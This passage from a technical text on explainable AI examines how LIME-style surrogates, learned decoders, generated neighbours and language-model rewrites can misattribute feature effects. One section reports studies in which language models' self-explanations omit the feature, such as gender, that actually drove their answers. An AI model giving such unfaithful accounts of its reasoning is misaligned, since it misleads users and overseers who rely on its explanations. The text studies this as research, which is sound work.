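Quartiles depend only on how the training values are distributed, so they match the model's thresholds only by chance. Sokol and Flach recommend fitting a decision tree to the black-box model's outputs and using its splits as bin edges. A decision tree divides the data with a series of questions such as "is $x_1$ above 6?", each chosen to make the outputs within each group as similar as possible. In the example, that one question describes the model completely.

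They tested the idea on two classification datasets (wine types and breast cancer diagnoses) and two regression datasets (Boston house prices and diabetes progression). They scored each way of dividing the data by how similar the target values were within each box. For classes, the score is the Gini impurity, the chance that two random draws from a box have different labels. For numbers, it is the mean squared distance from the box's average. They computed these scores for each whole dataset and for local neighbourhoods, which contained all points within 30 per cent of the largest distance between any two points.

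Trees reached the same purity with fewer boxes. The difference was largest after LIME's last step, which merges all the bins of a column except the instance's own. Even before that step, the quartile boxes needed far more divisions on the two regression datasets:

| Dataset and scope | Quartile boxes in use | Tree boxes needed to do better |
|---|---|---|
| House prices, whole dataset | 441 | 80 |
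| House prices, local | 337 | 64 |
| Diabetes, whole dataset | 428 | 224 |
| Diabetes, local | 245 | 112 |

The design of the comparison favours the tree, because Sokol and Flach fitted it to the same target values that they used for scoring, with a training criterion nearly identical to the score. The quartile boxes are set without using the targets, so the tree was bound to win given enough boxes. The diabetes dataset has 442 patients, and most of its 428 quartile boxes contain a single patient and are therefore perfectly pure. A tree with 224 boxes has about two patients in each, far too few for a readable explanation.

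They also used the datasets' own labels instead of a black-box model's outputs, and they argue that this doesn't affect the experiment's validity. It may still affect the numbers, because two similar patients can have very different outcomes by chance, and a tree needs extra boxes to fit these differences. A trained model's outputs usually vary more smoothly. A stronger test would fit the bins to a model's outputs and score them on newly drawn rows.

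The tree can also replace the linear surrogate. Sokol and colleagues explained a random forest's prediction for one carefully chosen point in the half-moons data. A linear surrogate without bins gave coefficients of −1.10 and 0.69 and would have misclassified part of one crescent. The tree gave a rule that predicts the blue class if the first feature is at most 0.265 or the second is above 0.609. The tree needs no mask or inverse, since each of its boxes is a region with its own prediction. However, the user gets conditions instead of one attribution per feature, and a tree that splits on one feature at a time needs many steps to follow a diagonal boundary.

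### Concepts with no way back

It's easy to pick a number from a bin, but many useful descriptions are harder to turn back into an input. A person might describe a photograph of a face as "smiling" and "wearing earrings", and a second neural network can learn to detect these attributes, which gives a forward map from photographs to descriptions. But "not smiling" doesn't determine the pixels of a photograph, and changing a smile also changes the cheeks and eyes.

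Bitton, Malach and colleagues (2022), in *Latent SHAP*, argue that LIME and SHAP can't handle such concepts because they require a fully invertible transformation. This overstates the requirement, since LIME's tables work with a random rule that is no true inverse. For smiles, however, even a random rule is hard to write. Their method therefore never builds an input for the changed description. It estimates the output from inputs whose descriptions are similar:

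1. The explainer draws a background set of inputs from the training distribution and describes each one with the forward map, $\phi$.
2. The explainer mixes the instance's raw features into the background inputs in many combinations. Each mixed input gets a description from $\phi$ and an output from the black-box model $f$. These pairs form a library.
3. For each mask over the concepts, the explainer takes the background descriptions and overwrites the kept concepts with the instance's values. If the mask keeps "earrings" and removes "smiling", the new description combines the instance's earrings with another person's expression.
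4. The explainer estimates the output for each new description as a weighted average of the outputs in the library.
5. The explainer averages these estimates for each mask and fits the surrogate with Kernel SHAP's weights.

For a new description $d$, the estimate in the fourth step is

$$\hat f(d)=\frac{\sum_i e^{\pi(\phi(x_i),\,d)}\,f(x_i)}{\sum_i e^{\pi(\phi(x_i),\,d)}}$$

where $x_i$ are the inputs in the library and $\pi$ is the closeness of two descriptions. The averages include everything else that differs between smiling and unsmiling people in the library, such as their age, so some of the credit for a smile may belong to a feature that the description omits.

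Taken literally, the formula also gives the closest possible input at most $e\approx2.7$ times the weight of the most distant one, because Bitton and colleagues define closeness with an exponential function that ranges from 0 to 1. They don't discuss this consequence. If 10 of 1,000 inputs in the library match the new description exactly and the others are far away, those 10 together get less than 3 per cent of the weight. All the estimates would then be close to the library's overall average, making the attributions much too small.

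They tested the method on a problem with a known inverse. The data had eight correlated features, and the class was 1 if the sum of the first four exceeded the sum of the last four. A logistic regression trained on 500 samples classified another 500 with 98.2 per cent accuracy. For the descriptions, they used principal component analysis (PCA), which re-expresses the features as weighted mixtures. PCA loses no information when all eight components are kept, so Kernel SHAP could use the exact inverse to provide the reference explanations.

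Cosine similarity, the measure of agreement, is 1 when two lists of attributions point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. With 200 background samples, Latent SHAP's attributions had an average similarity of 0.93 to the reference over the test samples, or an angle of about 22 degrees. A simpler method, which computed attributions for the raw features and then put them through the PCA, agreed poorly with the reference.

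Random noise added to each component imitated an imperfect forward map. With noise below 15 per cent of a component's standard deviation and more than 100 background samples, the average similarity was between 0.78 and 0.90. A similarity of 0.78 corresponds to an angle of about 39 degrees. Similarity declined more slowly with increasing noise when the background set was larger.

This is good evidence that borrowed predictions can recover the relative sizes of attributions for a nearly linear model with eight features. It provides little evidence about their absolute size, because cosine similarity would still be 1 if every attribution were a tenth of its proper value. The test also doesn't cover the situation for which Bitton and colleagues designed the method. With all components kept, each description belongs to exactly one input, but thousands of faces can share the description "smiling,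 with earrings". Random noise makes descriptions less precise, but unlike age or lighting, it has no systematic link to what the model uses.

The second test used faces from CelebA, a dataset of about 200,000 celebrity photographs with 40 yes-or-no labels each. The black-box model predicted the label "attractive", and the forward map, another network, predicted the other 39. The two networks' F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, were 78.5 and 82.7 per cent. The forward map had no inverse, so there was no reference explanation to compare against.

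Bitton and colleagues instead observed that the attributions across many photographs matched the correlations in the dataset. For instance, heavy makeup correlates with the label "attractive" and got positive attributions. But a method that averages the outputs of similar faces would tend to reproduce such correlations even if the model ignored makeup and relied on something that accompanies it. The size of the background set also affected the results. In one photograph, "high cheekbones" ranked seventh in importance with 50 background samples but was not in the top nine with 150.

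### Rebuilding inputs with a learned decoder

Another way to turn an abstract description into an input is to train a neural network, called a decoder, to do it. *LioNets* (Mollas, Bassiliades and Tsoumakas, 2022) does this for neural networks whose internals the explainer can access. It treats the numbers in the network's penultimate layer, the last one before the output, as a code for the input, and trains the decoder to restore the input from that code.

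To explain a prediction, LioNets adds noise to the instance's code, usually thousands of times. It first changes one number in the code at a time, at three noise levels, and then changes random groups of numbers if it needs more neighbours. The decoder turns each altered code into an input, and the network classifies that input. A ridge regression is then fitted to predict the network's outputs from the decoded features, with each neighbour weighted by the distance between its code and the original. The regression's features are words or sensor readings, so the user doesn't have to interpret the code.

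Mollas and colleagues argue that this produces neighbours that are closer in meaning. Deleting words from a six-word message can give only 64 texts, whereas altering the codes can introduce related words. LioNets can therefore assign attributions to words that aren't in the message. For one text message with a spam probability of 10.27 per cent, it identified "ad" as an absent word that would matter, and adding it lowered the probability to 9.87 per cent.

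A classifier needn't keep information that doesn't help it classify. If two inputs have the same code, no decoder can tell them apart, and it can at best return something typical. In their examples, this happens even before anyone adds noise. The decoder restored one 13-word message without "each", "even", "never" and "reason", inserting "for", "it", "the" and "you" instead, and it added "not" to another message.

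These errors change which texts the explanation is about, and the instance may lie outside its own neighbourhood. They don't corrupt the regression data, because the network classifies the decoded text and the surrogate receives the features of that same text. In the threshold example, suppose the instance is 6.1 and the decoder restores it as 5.9. With little noise, all the neighbours fall below 6 and the surrogate shows no effect for $x_1$, although a small reduction from 6.1 would change the output.

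The weights can't correct this, because LioNets measures distance between codes, before decoding. A badly garbled text gets a high weight if its code is close to the original's. The noise may shift the neighbourhood further. As printed, the algorithm centres the noise for each number in the code on that number's average in the training data, so the neighbours are centred on the instance's code only if all those averages are zero.

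An explainer can first check the reconstruction by decoding the unaltered code and comparing the model's output on the result with its output on the instance. The predicted classes for original and decoded test messages agreed with an F1 score of 97 per cent in the spam data and 99 per cent in the hate speech data. These scores suggest that decoding largely preserves the model's output, but they don't show which words produced it. For numerical data, an explainer can also re-centre the neighbourhood on the instance by adding the difference between the instance and its reconstruction to every neighbour, but words can't be shifted this way.

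A decoder can also fail to vary some of the input's words. In the hate speech test, LioNets often added related words but never fully removed some of the original ones. A linear surrogate can't estimate the effect of a word that is always present. Mollas and colleagues therefore created a variant, LioNets WA (for "word apheresis", or removal), which adds a copy of the text for each word, with that word deleted. The variant thus uses LIME's type of inverse mapping for the words the user wants explained.

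The explanations were evaluated by changing each feature and checking whether the network's output moved as the attribution implied. The table gives the percentage of attributions that failed this check on test data, so lower is better. The engine data are sensor readings from simulated jet engines, and the network predicts either whether an engine needs maintenance or how long it will last. Gradient×Input multiplies each feature by the network's sensitivity to it and needs no neighbourhood.

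| Task | LIME | LioNets | LioNets WA | Gradient×Input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam messages | 33.9 | 36.3 | 33.2 | 28.9 |
| Hate speech | 36.1 | 46.7 | 27.9 | – |
| Engine maintenance | 45.0 | 35.0 | – | 19.2 |
| Engine lifetime | 28.7 | 29.8 | – | 21.6 |

Mollas and colleagues report that, averaged over training and test data, 29.62 per cent of LioNets' attributions failed, against 33.59 per cent of LIME's. Their figure for LioNets uses the WA variant for both text tasks. With the original version throughout, the average is 34.3 per cent, slightly worse than LIME's, so the overall lead depends on the WA variant's added word deletions. On test data, the original version beat LIME only for engine maintenance, though it did much better on the spam training data, where 9.6 per cent of its attributions failed against 23.5 per cent of LIME's.

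Gradient×Input had the lowest failure rate in all three tasks where it could be run. LioNets also requires access to the network, so someone who can use it can often use gradients too. In that case, the main advantage of LioNets is that it suggests words absent from the input.

The spam results also show that a surrogate with high fidelity can give unfaithful attributions. LioNets WA's surrogate reproduced the network's outputs with an average error that rounds to 0.0000, yet a third of its attributions failed the check on test messages. LIME's surrogate had an average error of 0.013 and almost the same failure rate.

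### Generating neighbours from the data

Botari, Hvilshøj and colleagues (2020), in *MeLIME*, apply sampling first to images and text as well as tables. A generator produces complete inputs near the instance, and a forward map then turns them into whatever description the user prefers. The generator has to provide the locality, and they offer four of them:

- For tables with few columns, the generator picks a training row within a chosen distance of the instance and adds Gaussian noise to it.
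- For wider tables, it does the same after PCA has reduced the rows to a few components, then converts the result back to the original columns.
- For images, a variational autoencoder, a network trained both to compress inputs and to restore them, adds noise to the compressed instance and decodes it.
- For text, the generator replaces one random word with another that has a similar word2vec embedding, which is learned from the contexts in which a word occurs.

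MeLIME generates neighbours in batches and refits the surrogate after each batch. It stops when the coefficients and the surrogate's error have stabilised, so the user doesn't have to guess a sample size.

The clearest demonstration uses points along a spiral. A neural network took a point's two coordinates and predicted the length of the spiral up to that point, with an $R^2$ of 0.999 on held-out points. At the instance (0, 8), the curve is almost horizontal, so moving along it mainly changes $x_1$, and the length falls as $x_1$ rises. MeLIME assigned most of the importance to $x_1$, with the correct sign, whereas LIME assigned most of it to $x_2$.

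Botari and colleagues say LIME's answer is incorrect because LIME samples points in the gaps between the spiral's arms, where the network had no training data. But the network still returns outputs there, and increasing only $x_2$ moves the point towards the next arm, where the spiral is much longer. Whether these outputs should count depends on whether the user wants to know only about realistic inputs.

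LIME and MeLIME each explained a prediction for one flower, made by a random forest trained on the iris data. LIME's surrogate differed from the forest by about 0.12 and MeLIME's by at most 0.04. Both explanations broadly fit the expectation that petal measurements matter most. As with *ABLE*, the lower error is weak evidence of a better explanation, because the two surrogates came from different neighbourhoods.

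The PCA generator used for this flower is also limited because it sets the discarded components to zero when it converts rows back. If it kept two components out of four, every generated flower would lie on a single plane in the four-measurement space, and infinitely many sets of four coefficients would fit the outputs equally well. A ridge penalty would favor the smallest coefficients, so the importance assigned to sepals and petals would partly reflect the penalty instead of the forest.

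The evidence for images and text consists of individual examples. For a handwritten five, MeLIME marked the pixels that would strengthen or weaken the classification and generated digits that the network rated as more or less like a five. The text example is a film review that a simple classifier, 75 per cent accurate, rated as positive with a probability of 0.71. Replacing "refreshing" with "dull" lowered the probability to 0.47, in line with the high importance MeLIME gave to "refreshing".

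Another replacement turned "technology for the masses" into "technology for touching masses" and raised the probability to 0.82. Botari and colleagues reasonably take this as a sign that the classifier is unreliable, since "touching" shouldn't raise the probability there. But it also shows that the generator doesn't stay close to the original meaning. "The" is unimportant in the review, yet its position can look important if the generator fills it with emotional adjectives. The attribution then applies to the position and its possible replacements, as it did when a language model filled the gaps.

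## When does an explanation credit a feature with the effect of something it leaves out?

An inverse mapping $h$ often changes more than the features in the explanation. For example, a language model that replaces one word may also change the tone of the sentence. If the black-box model $f$ responds to the tone, the surrogate has to assign that effect to a feature it includes, as it did with the effect of the grey patches' sharp edges.

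### The size of the spurious attribution

Suppose a model scores letters by $f=\alpha a+\beta u$, where $a$ is a letter's length and $u$ is its politeness. The explanation includes length only, so politeness is an unrepresented feature. With one feature, the surrogate's least-squares slope is the covariance of $a$ and the output divided by the variance of $a$. Substituting the formula for $f$ gives

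$$w=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(a,f)}{\mathrm{Var}(a)}=\alpha+\beta\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(a,u)}{\mathrm{Var}(a)}$$

The last fraction is the slope of $u$ on $a$, which is how much politeness rises on average when $h$ makes a letter one unit longer. Statisticians call the added term omitted-variable bias. If the explanation lists several features, the slope comes from a regression of $u$ on all of them.

Now let $f=a+3u$, where both features are scaled to have variance 1, and suppose their correlation in ordinary letters is 0.8. The explainer varies length and can set politeness in three ways. The last two columns show the same comparison for $f=3u$, a model that ignores length.

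| How $h$ sets politeness | Slope for $a+3u$ | $R^2$ | Slope for $3u$ | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the original letter's value | 1 | 1.00 | 0 | – |
| Draws it independently of length | 1 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.00 |
| Draws a value typical for the length | 3.4 | 0.78 | 2.4 | 0.64 |

In the bottom row, the slope is $1+3\times0.8=3.4$. The output's variance is $1+9+2\times3\times0.8=14.8$, and the surrogate reproduces $3.4^2=11.56$ of it, or 78 per cent. Choosing between the last two designs by $R^2$ would give the wrong slope.

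The surrogate gives length a slope of 2.4, with an $R^2$ of 0.64, even though the model ignores length. Good fidelity therefore doesn't rule out a spurious attribution, and neither does perfect fidelity. If the explainer builds many letters of each length and records their average score, the random variation in politeness averages out. As long as average politeness rises linearly with length, $R^2$ approaches 1 while the slope stays at 2.4.

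The bias can also reverse a ranking. If the model and the explanation also include a feature $b$, with an effect of 2 and no correlation with the other two features, then the true effect of $b$ is twice that of length, but the explanation gives length 3.4 and $b$ only 2. *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals* (Gat, Calderon and colleagues, 2023) calls an explanation method order-faithful if it ranks features by their true effects, and treats this as a minimum requirement for faithfulness.

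A slope of 3.4 can be the right answer if the question is about the total effect of length rather than its direct effect. In one of Gat and colleagues' examples, a model reads patients' messages and suggests a diagnosis. A bad cough can cause a sore throat, so the total effect of a cough on the diagnosis includes the effect of the sore throat it causes. The direct effect holds the sore throat fixed. Someone who wants to know what the model responds to needs the direct effect, which for length is 1 in the first model and 0 in the second. The correlation of 0.8 isn't enough to establish the total effect, because experienced writers might write letters that are both longer and politer, without either trait causing the other.

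### LIME's limit on the number of features

LIME can produce this bias even when the replacements have no side effects. It fits the final surrogate only to the units it selected for display, so the remaining units become omitted variables.

Consider a review of 50 distinct words in which ten words have strong effects and each of the other 40 lowers the score by 0.01. The default text sampler first decides how many words to delete, so words tend to disappear together. With the default kernel, any two mask entries have a correlation of about 0.18. If LIME selects the ten strong words and refits the surrogate to them, the other 40 words' combined effect of −0.4 shifts each coefficient by

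$$\frac{0.18}{1+9\times0.18}\times(-0.4)\approx-0.03$$

The explainer can avoid this by fitting coefficients for all 50 words and then displaying only ten. The problem is much smaller for images because LIME's sampler removes each region independently.

### When the bias disappears

The bias disappears if $u$ has the same distribution for every combination of values of the represented features. The average contribution of $u$ to the output is then constant, so it affects only the surrogate's intercept. This holds for any shape of $u$'s effect, provided that the effect adds to those of the other features.

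A zero slope of $u$ on $a$ is a weaker condition and isn't always enough. Suppose $u$ is 0 when a mask removes $a$, and is −1 or 1 with equal probability when the mask keeps it. The average of $u$ is zero in both cases, so the slope is zero. But if $f=u^2$, the output is 1 with $a$ kept and 0 with $a$ removed, so $a$ gets a coefficient of 1 even though $f$ doesn't use it.

The condition must also hold after weighting. Suppose $h$ alters $a$ and $u$ independently, each half the time. The explainer gives a weight of 1 to inputs with neither altered, 0.5 to inputs with one altered and 0 to inputs with both altered. After weighting, $u$ is altered in a third of the inputs that keep $a$ and in none of those that alter $a$. If the model returns 1 when $u$ is unaltered and 0 otherwise, $a$ gets a coefficient of −1/3 although the model doesn't use it. Weighting can cause this whenever the weight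 depends on the whole rebuilt input, as it does in LIME-LLM, but not when it depends only on the mask.

Interactions between $a$ and $u$ affect the coefficient even when the condition holds. For $f=a+3u+2au$, one more unit of $a$ changes the output by $1+2u$. The coefficient of $a$ is therefore 5 if the explainer holds $u$ at 2, and 1 if it draws $u$ independently with a mean of zero. Both are real effects of $a$, the first for one letter and the second averaged over many. The average can also hide a strong effect. For $f=au$, one more unit of $a$ changes the output by $u$, which averages zero even if it is large for individual letters.

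### Holding the omitted feature fixed

The most direct remedy is to keep $u$ at its original value, which is easy for tables. If an explanation covers five of 30 columns, the explainer can copy the other 25 from the instance. In a text, however, the same words often carry several features, so changing one feature may require changing another.

*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) reduces this difficulty by using questions that state most facts about a person in separate short clauses. It instructs a language model to edit only the clauses that state the chosen concept and to add no new facts. This is a good design for a test set, but few texts that people want explained have their facts separated this clearly.

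Someone with access to a model's internal representations can try to make the change there. *MUtE* (Saillenfest, 2026) derives a way to erase a concept from a representation while keeping as much unrelated information as possible, and a matching rule for switching the concept to another value. This method preserves a feature the explanation leaves out only to the extent that the representation keeps that feature separate from the concept. If the model encodes politeness and length in the same numbers, erasing one also alters the other.

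### Drawing it independently

Independent draws remove the bias in the example, but they lower $R^2$ to 0.10 and create unusual inputs. Letters two standard deviations longer than average have a mean politeness of $0.8\times2=1.6$, with a standard deviation of 0.6 if both features are normally distributed. An independent draw can easily pair such a letter with a politeness of −2, which is six standard deviations below the mean for letters of that length.

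*Position* (2026), a paper arguing that explainable AI is really about causality, traces many of LIME's failures to inputs of this kind. It objects that the surrogate captures the model's arbitrary behaviour on them and misses "the true causal mechanism". This objection conflates the model with the process that produces the letters. A surrogate that gives length a slope of 1 describes the scoring model correctly, whatever causes people to write long, polite letters. The stronger part of the objection is that a real model, unlike $a+3u$, may behave differently on inputs far from its training data.

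*Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* (Apley, 2016) describes the same choice in plotting a model's average prediction against one feature. If the other features take the values that usually accompany the plotted feature, the plot mixes their effects with that feature's effect. If their values are drawn independently of the plotted feature, the plot depends on predictions far from any data. In one illustration, 200 points lie close to a diagonal line, but independent draws at $x_1=0.3$ still take $x_2$ from its whole range.

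His solution, accumulated local effects, moves the plotted feature a short distance in real rows and leaves the rest of each row unchanged. It averages the resulting changes in the prediction among rows with similar values of the plotted feature, then adds up these averages along the feature's range. For $a+3u$ this gives the correct slope of 1, because each comparison holds $u$ fixed at a value that occurs with that $a$. A local surrogate could use the same idea by fitting differences between paired inputs. But the method works only if the explainer can change $a$ alone, so it suits tables much better than texts.

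### Measuring it and adding it to the surrogate

An explainer who can measure politeness can include it in the regression. With exact measurements, the surrogate for $a+3u$ has coefficients of 1 and 3 and fits perfectly, even if $h$ changes both features together. The two features must not be perfectly correlated, however, because no regression could then separate their effects.

Measurement error brings some of the bias back. Suppose an automatic rating of politeness has random errors with a standard deviation of 0.6. The coefficient for length is then 2.2, halfway between the correct 1 and the fully biased 3.4, and the coefficient for politeness is 1.5 instead of 3. A user who sees politeness in the explanation may wrongly assume that the surrogate has fully accounted for it.

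No list of measured features can fully describe a text. *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (2024) estimates the effect of one feature using a numerical summary of the rest of the text. It treats whatever the summary misses as an omitted variable and calculates upper and lower bounds on the effect. It also notes that a more detailed summary misses less but makes it harder to find texts that match on the summary and differ in the feature under study.

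Bahadori and Heckerman (2020), in *Debiasing Concept-based Explanations with Causal Analysis*, try to remove the effect of unmeasured features with a two-stage regression based on instrumental variables. An instrument is a variable related to $a$ but unrelated to $u$. The first stage predicts $a$ from the instrument, and the second stage uses that prediction in place of $a$, which leaves out the part of $a$ that varies with $u$. They report that this improved concept rankings on synthetic and real data. A local surrogate's randomly drawn mask fails as an instrument whenever the inverse mapping changes $u$ along with $a$.

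### Matching and generated counterfactuals

A counterfactual is a version of an input in which one feature has a different value and the rest stays the same. Gat and colleagues compared two ways of approximating counterfactuals for text. One is to ask a language model to change one concept while holding other named concepts fixed, and the other is to search existing texts for a close match that already has the new value. Both estimate the effect by subtracting the output of the model being explained on the original from its output on the counterfactual. Neither method fits a local surrogate, but the edit or match still serves as the inverse mapping.

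Their main test used CEBaB, a collection of restaurant reviews that people had edited to change one concept at a time: food, service, ambiance or noise. They explained five models that predict a review's star rating and averaged the results over 24 kinds of edit. The error is the distance between the estimated effect and the effect of the human edit, averaged over three measures of distance. The right-hand column averages the effects from ten generated or matched texts.

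| Source of the counterfactual | Error with one text | Error with ten texts |
|---|---|---|
| Small language model trained on human edits | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| ChatGPT with three examples | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| ChatGPT without examples | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Closest match in a learned embedding | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Random review with the same other concepts | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Random review with the new value | 0.66 | 0.54 |

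Matching on the other three concepts reduced the error only from 0.66 to 0.58. A matched review comes from another writer and differs in style, length and everything else that the four concepts don't cover. The learned embedding did better because Gat and colleagues trained it to place reviews close to their ChatGPT-written counterfactuals. When they added the human edits to the candidates, the embedding's error fell to 0.09, so the main problem was a lack of good matches among the original 730 or so reviews. Matching is still attractive for large jobs because it can be up to 1,000 times faster than generation.

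Averaging ten texts reduced every error, with the largest drop, 0.12, for the random reviews. This isn't evidence that averaging removes omitted-variable bias. Averaging cancels random differences, but no amount of it removes a side effect that occurs in every edit.

The small model's lead over ChatGPT should also be interpreted cautiously, because the small model was trained on edits by the same project's annotators. Imitating those annotators lowers a model's error score, even when the imitation includes side effects of their edits. In a second test, on tweets, GPT-4 wrote the reference counterfactuals, and ChatGPT was compared with the matching methods. ChatGPT again beat them, with an average error of 0.39 against 0.59 for the learned embedding and 0.66 for random matches, but two related language models may well edit text in similar ways.

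Gat and colleagues also prove that explanations from approximate counterfactuals are always order-faithful. The proof assumes that the average prediction for the approximate counterfactuals equals the prediction under a true intervention. An editor that makes letters politer whenever it lengthens them would break that equality. The method also requires a causal graph, a diagram of which concepts influence which, to determine what the editor should hold fixed. If an unrepresented feature is also missing from the graph, the editor has no instruction to hold it fixed.

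### Rewriting twice

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, accept that a language model will change more of a response than it should, and try to cancel the effects of the extra changes. They study reward models, which score responses and help developers train language models towards human preferences. They estimate the average effect of an attribute, such as length, over a dataset instead of explaining one prediction.

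The obvious method rewrites a long response to be short and compares the two scores. RATE then asks the language model to make the short version long again, and compares the two rewritten versions with each other. For the letters, let $u_0$ be the politeness of the original long letter, $u_1$ that of the short rewrite, and $u_2$ that of the second, long rewrite. If the long and short versions differ by one unit of length, the estimates for $f=a+3u$ are

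$$\text{one rewrite: } 1+3(u_0-u_1)\qquad\text{two rewrites: } 1+3(u_2-u_1)$$

If rewriting brings every letter to about the same politeness, $u_2$ and $u_1$ are equal and the error vanishes. The distribution of $u$ then no longer depends on $a$, which is the condition from earlier.

Reber and colleagues prove that RATE gives the right answer on average under two assumptions. The side effects of rewriting must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and they must not interact with the attribute or with the unchanged parts of the text in determining the score. The second assumption is necessary because RATE measures the attribute's effect in rewritten text, and an interaction could make that effect differ from the one in the original text.

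One test of RATE used a feature that should have no effect, whether a film review starts with a vowel. Typos were added only to the reviews that started with a vowel. GPT-4o wrote all the rewrites and corrected typos without being asked. One review with typos scored −7.6. Its first rewrite, which started with a consonant, scored −5.6. The second rewrite started with a vowel again and also scored −5.6. The single-rewrite estimate for this review is $-7.6-(-5.6)=-2$, while RATE compares the two rewrites and gives zero. Over the whole dataset, the single-rewrite estimate became more negative as more typos were added, and RATE's estimate stayed close to zero.

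Another test used a sentiment classifier, which should respond very little to length. Reber and colleagues selected about 9,000 film reviews and gradually increased the correlation between length and positive sentiment, until every positive review was long and every negative one short. The difference between the average scores of long and short reviews changed greatly with the correlation. Both rewriting methods estimated an effect of length near zero, although the single-rewrite estimate drifted downwards and the RATE estimate didn't.

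These tests suit RATE because the side effect, correcting typos, is the same in both directions. Suppose the rewriter instead raises politeness by 0.8 when it lengthens a letter and lowers it by 0.8 when it shortens one. Then $u_2-u_1$ is 0.8, and RATE returns 3.4. RATE removes differences between original and rewritten text, but it can't remove the kind of side effect that caused the bias in the opening example.

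The printed rewrites include side effects that look one-sided. GPT-4o turned a neutral question about folding clothes into a negative one about whether they should be "annoyingly the same size". In another case, the dataset labelled a response as negative even though the response called bouillabaisse a great example of a seafood soup. That response scored 0.100, its positive rewrite 0.102 and the negative second rewrite 0.051. The estimated effect of positive sentiment is 0.002 with one rewrite and 0.052 with two, mainly because the original wasn't negative. A gap between the two estimates can therefore come from wrong labels as well as from side effects.

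On several leading reward models, RATE gave much smaller estimates of the effect of length than a plain comparison of average scores did. Reber and colleagues conclude that the reported "length bias" of such models may be mostly an artefact of that comparison. The gap between the two estimates shows that length is correlated with other features in the data, but it doesn't establish that RATE's estimates are right, because the true effect of length on these models' scores is unknown.

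### Edits that change too much or too little

Language models also explain their own answers in words, and these explanations can leave out the feature that mattered. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, asked GPT-3.5 to choose between a man and a woman for a nursing job. It chose the woman in 74 per cent of 100 trials. When they swapped the genders and changed nothing else, it chose the other candidate, now the woman, in 70 per cent. Its explanations often cited age, traits and skills but never gender.

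To measure this more generally, they had GPT-4o list the concepts in each question and then write versions with one concept replaced or removed. They collected 50 answers to each version. They measured a concept's effect as the change in the distribution of answers, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. To make the estimates more stable, they used a Bayesian hierarchical model, which treats concepts of the same type as having effects of similar size across questions. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the concepts' effects and how often the explanations cite them as reasons.

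| Model | Social bias questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

The brackets give 90 per cent credible intervals. With only 30 questions per task, the intervals overlap too much to show that GPT-3.5's explanations were more faithful than those of the two newer models.

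Matton and colleagues report where the edits failed. In one question, GPT-4o was supposed to swap the races of a Black man and a White woman, but it also swapped their genders. Because race and gender changed together, any effect of gender would be counted as an effect of race. In a medical question, it removed the body mass index along with the vital signs. It also left some edits unfinished. For example, it deleted the word "man" from a patient's description but kept "he". Other problems came from the list of concepts, which in one question had separate entries for the patient's symptoms and the reason for the visit, although the text of both was identical.

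The hierarchical model can't correct such errors. It reduces random noise by combining questions, so a side effect common to many questions would only look better established. The divergence is also never negative, so each change in the answers increases the concept's apparent effect, whereas in a surrogate's slope, side effects in opposite directions can cancel.

Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, measured how large this problem can be. When they swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9 per cent of them. When they only paraphrased one sentence, it changed its answer in 14.1 per cent. They argue that every edit of a text changes both the intended feature and the wording, so an explainer should compare the edit with a paraphrase that alters a similar share of the text. In one task, raising the share of text that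 the paraphrases altered from 5 to 60 per cent raised the rate of changed answers from 6 to 14 per cent.

They then repeated an earlier study of 100 patient descriptions, which had found that two Llama models were sensitive to gender and writing style. Of 120 comparisons with matched paraphrases, five were statistically significant. All five concerned exclamations and other expressive language in the smaller model, and none concerned gender. Asking the model the same question repeatedly was a much weaker control. Of 24 combinations of edit, task and model, 14 showed more change than repeating the question did, but 12 of those 14 showed no more change than the paraphrases did.

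Gender may still have had an effect in these results, because the sample was small and paraphrasing a medical case can change its meaning, which makes the comparison too strict. The method did find an effect in a larger test with 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses. Changing a biography from male to female lowered Qwen3-32B's log-odds of choosing "professor" by about 0.5. It changed the model's answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did, so most of the effect was visible only in the probabilities and their direction.

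A paraphrase baseline accounts for the model's general sensitivity to wording, but it can't identify another feature that changed along with the intended one. If an edit meant to change race also changes gender, and the model responds strongly to gender, the measured effect will easily exceed the baseline, and the explanation will still attribute it to race. Someone has to compare the texts before and after the edit to catch that error.

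## Should the neighbourhood contain only realistic inputs?

An inverse mapping can fill in a removed feature with a value that fits the kept features, or with one chosen regardless of them. In the letter example, disregarding the kept features gave length its correct slope but produced letters unlike any that people write. Researchers who explain tabular models with Shapley values have argued over this choice since at least 2019.

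Let $x_S$ be the instance's values for the features that the mask $z$ keeps, and let $X_R$ be random values for the removed ones. The two camps define the black-box model's average output for a mask differently:

$$F_{\text{ind}}(z)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_R)\bigr]\qquad\qquad F_{\text{cond}}(z)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_R)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr]$$

For $F_{\text{ind}}$, the explainer draws independently, copying the removed features' values from a randomly chosen row of data. These values are consistent with each other but may not be consistent with the kept ones. For $F_{\text{cond}}$, the explainer draws conditionally, using only rows that share the instance's kept values. Such rows are rare, so conditional draws usually require a statistical model of how the features depend on each other. If that model is right, every input in the neighbourhood is realistic.

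### Credit for a feature that the model ignores

Suppose a credit model scores applicants by $f=3b$, where $b$ is the length of their credit history. The application also states their age, $a$, which the model ignores. Both features are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. The applicant whose score is being explained has $a=b=1$ and a score of 3. Among people with $a=1$, the average credit history is 0.8, so when the mask keeps only age, drawing credit history conditional on age gives an average score of $3\times0.8=2.4$.

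| Kept features | Average score, independent draws | Average score, conditional draws |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Age only | 0 | 2.4 |
| Credit history only | 3 | 3 |
| Both | 3 | 3 |

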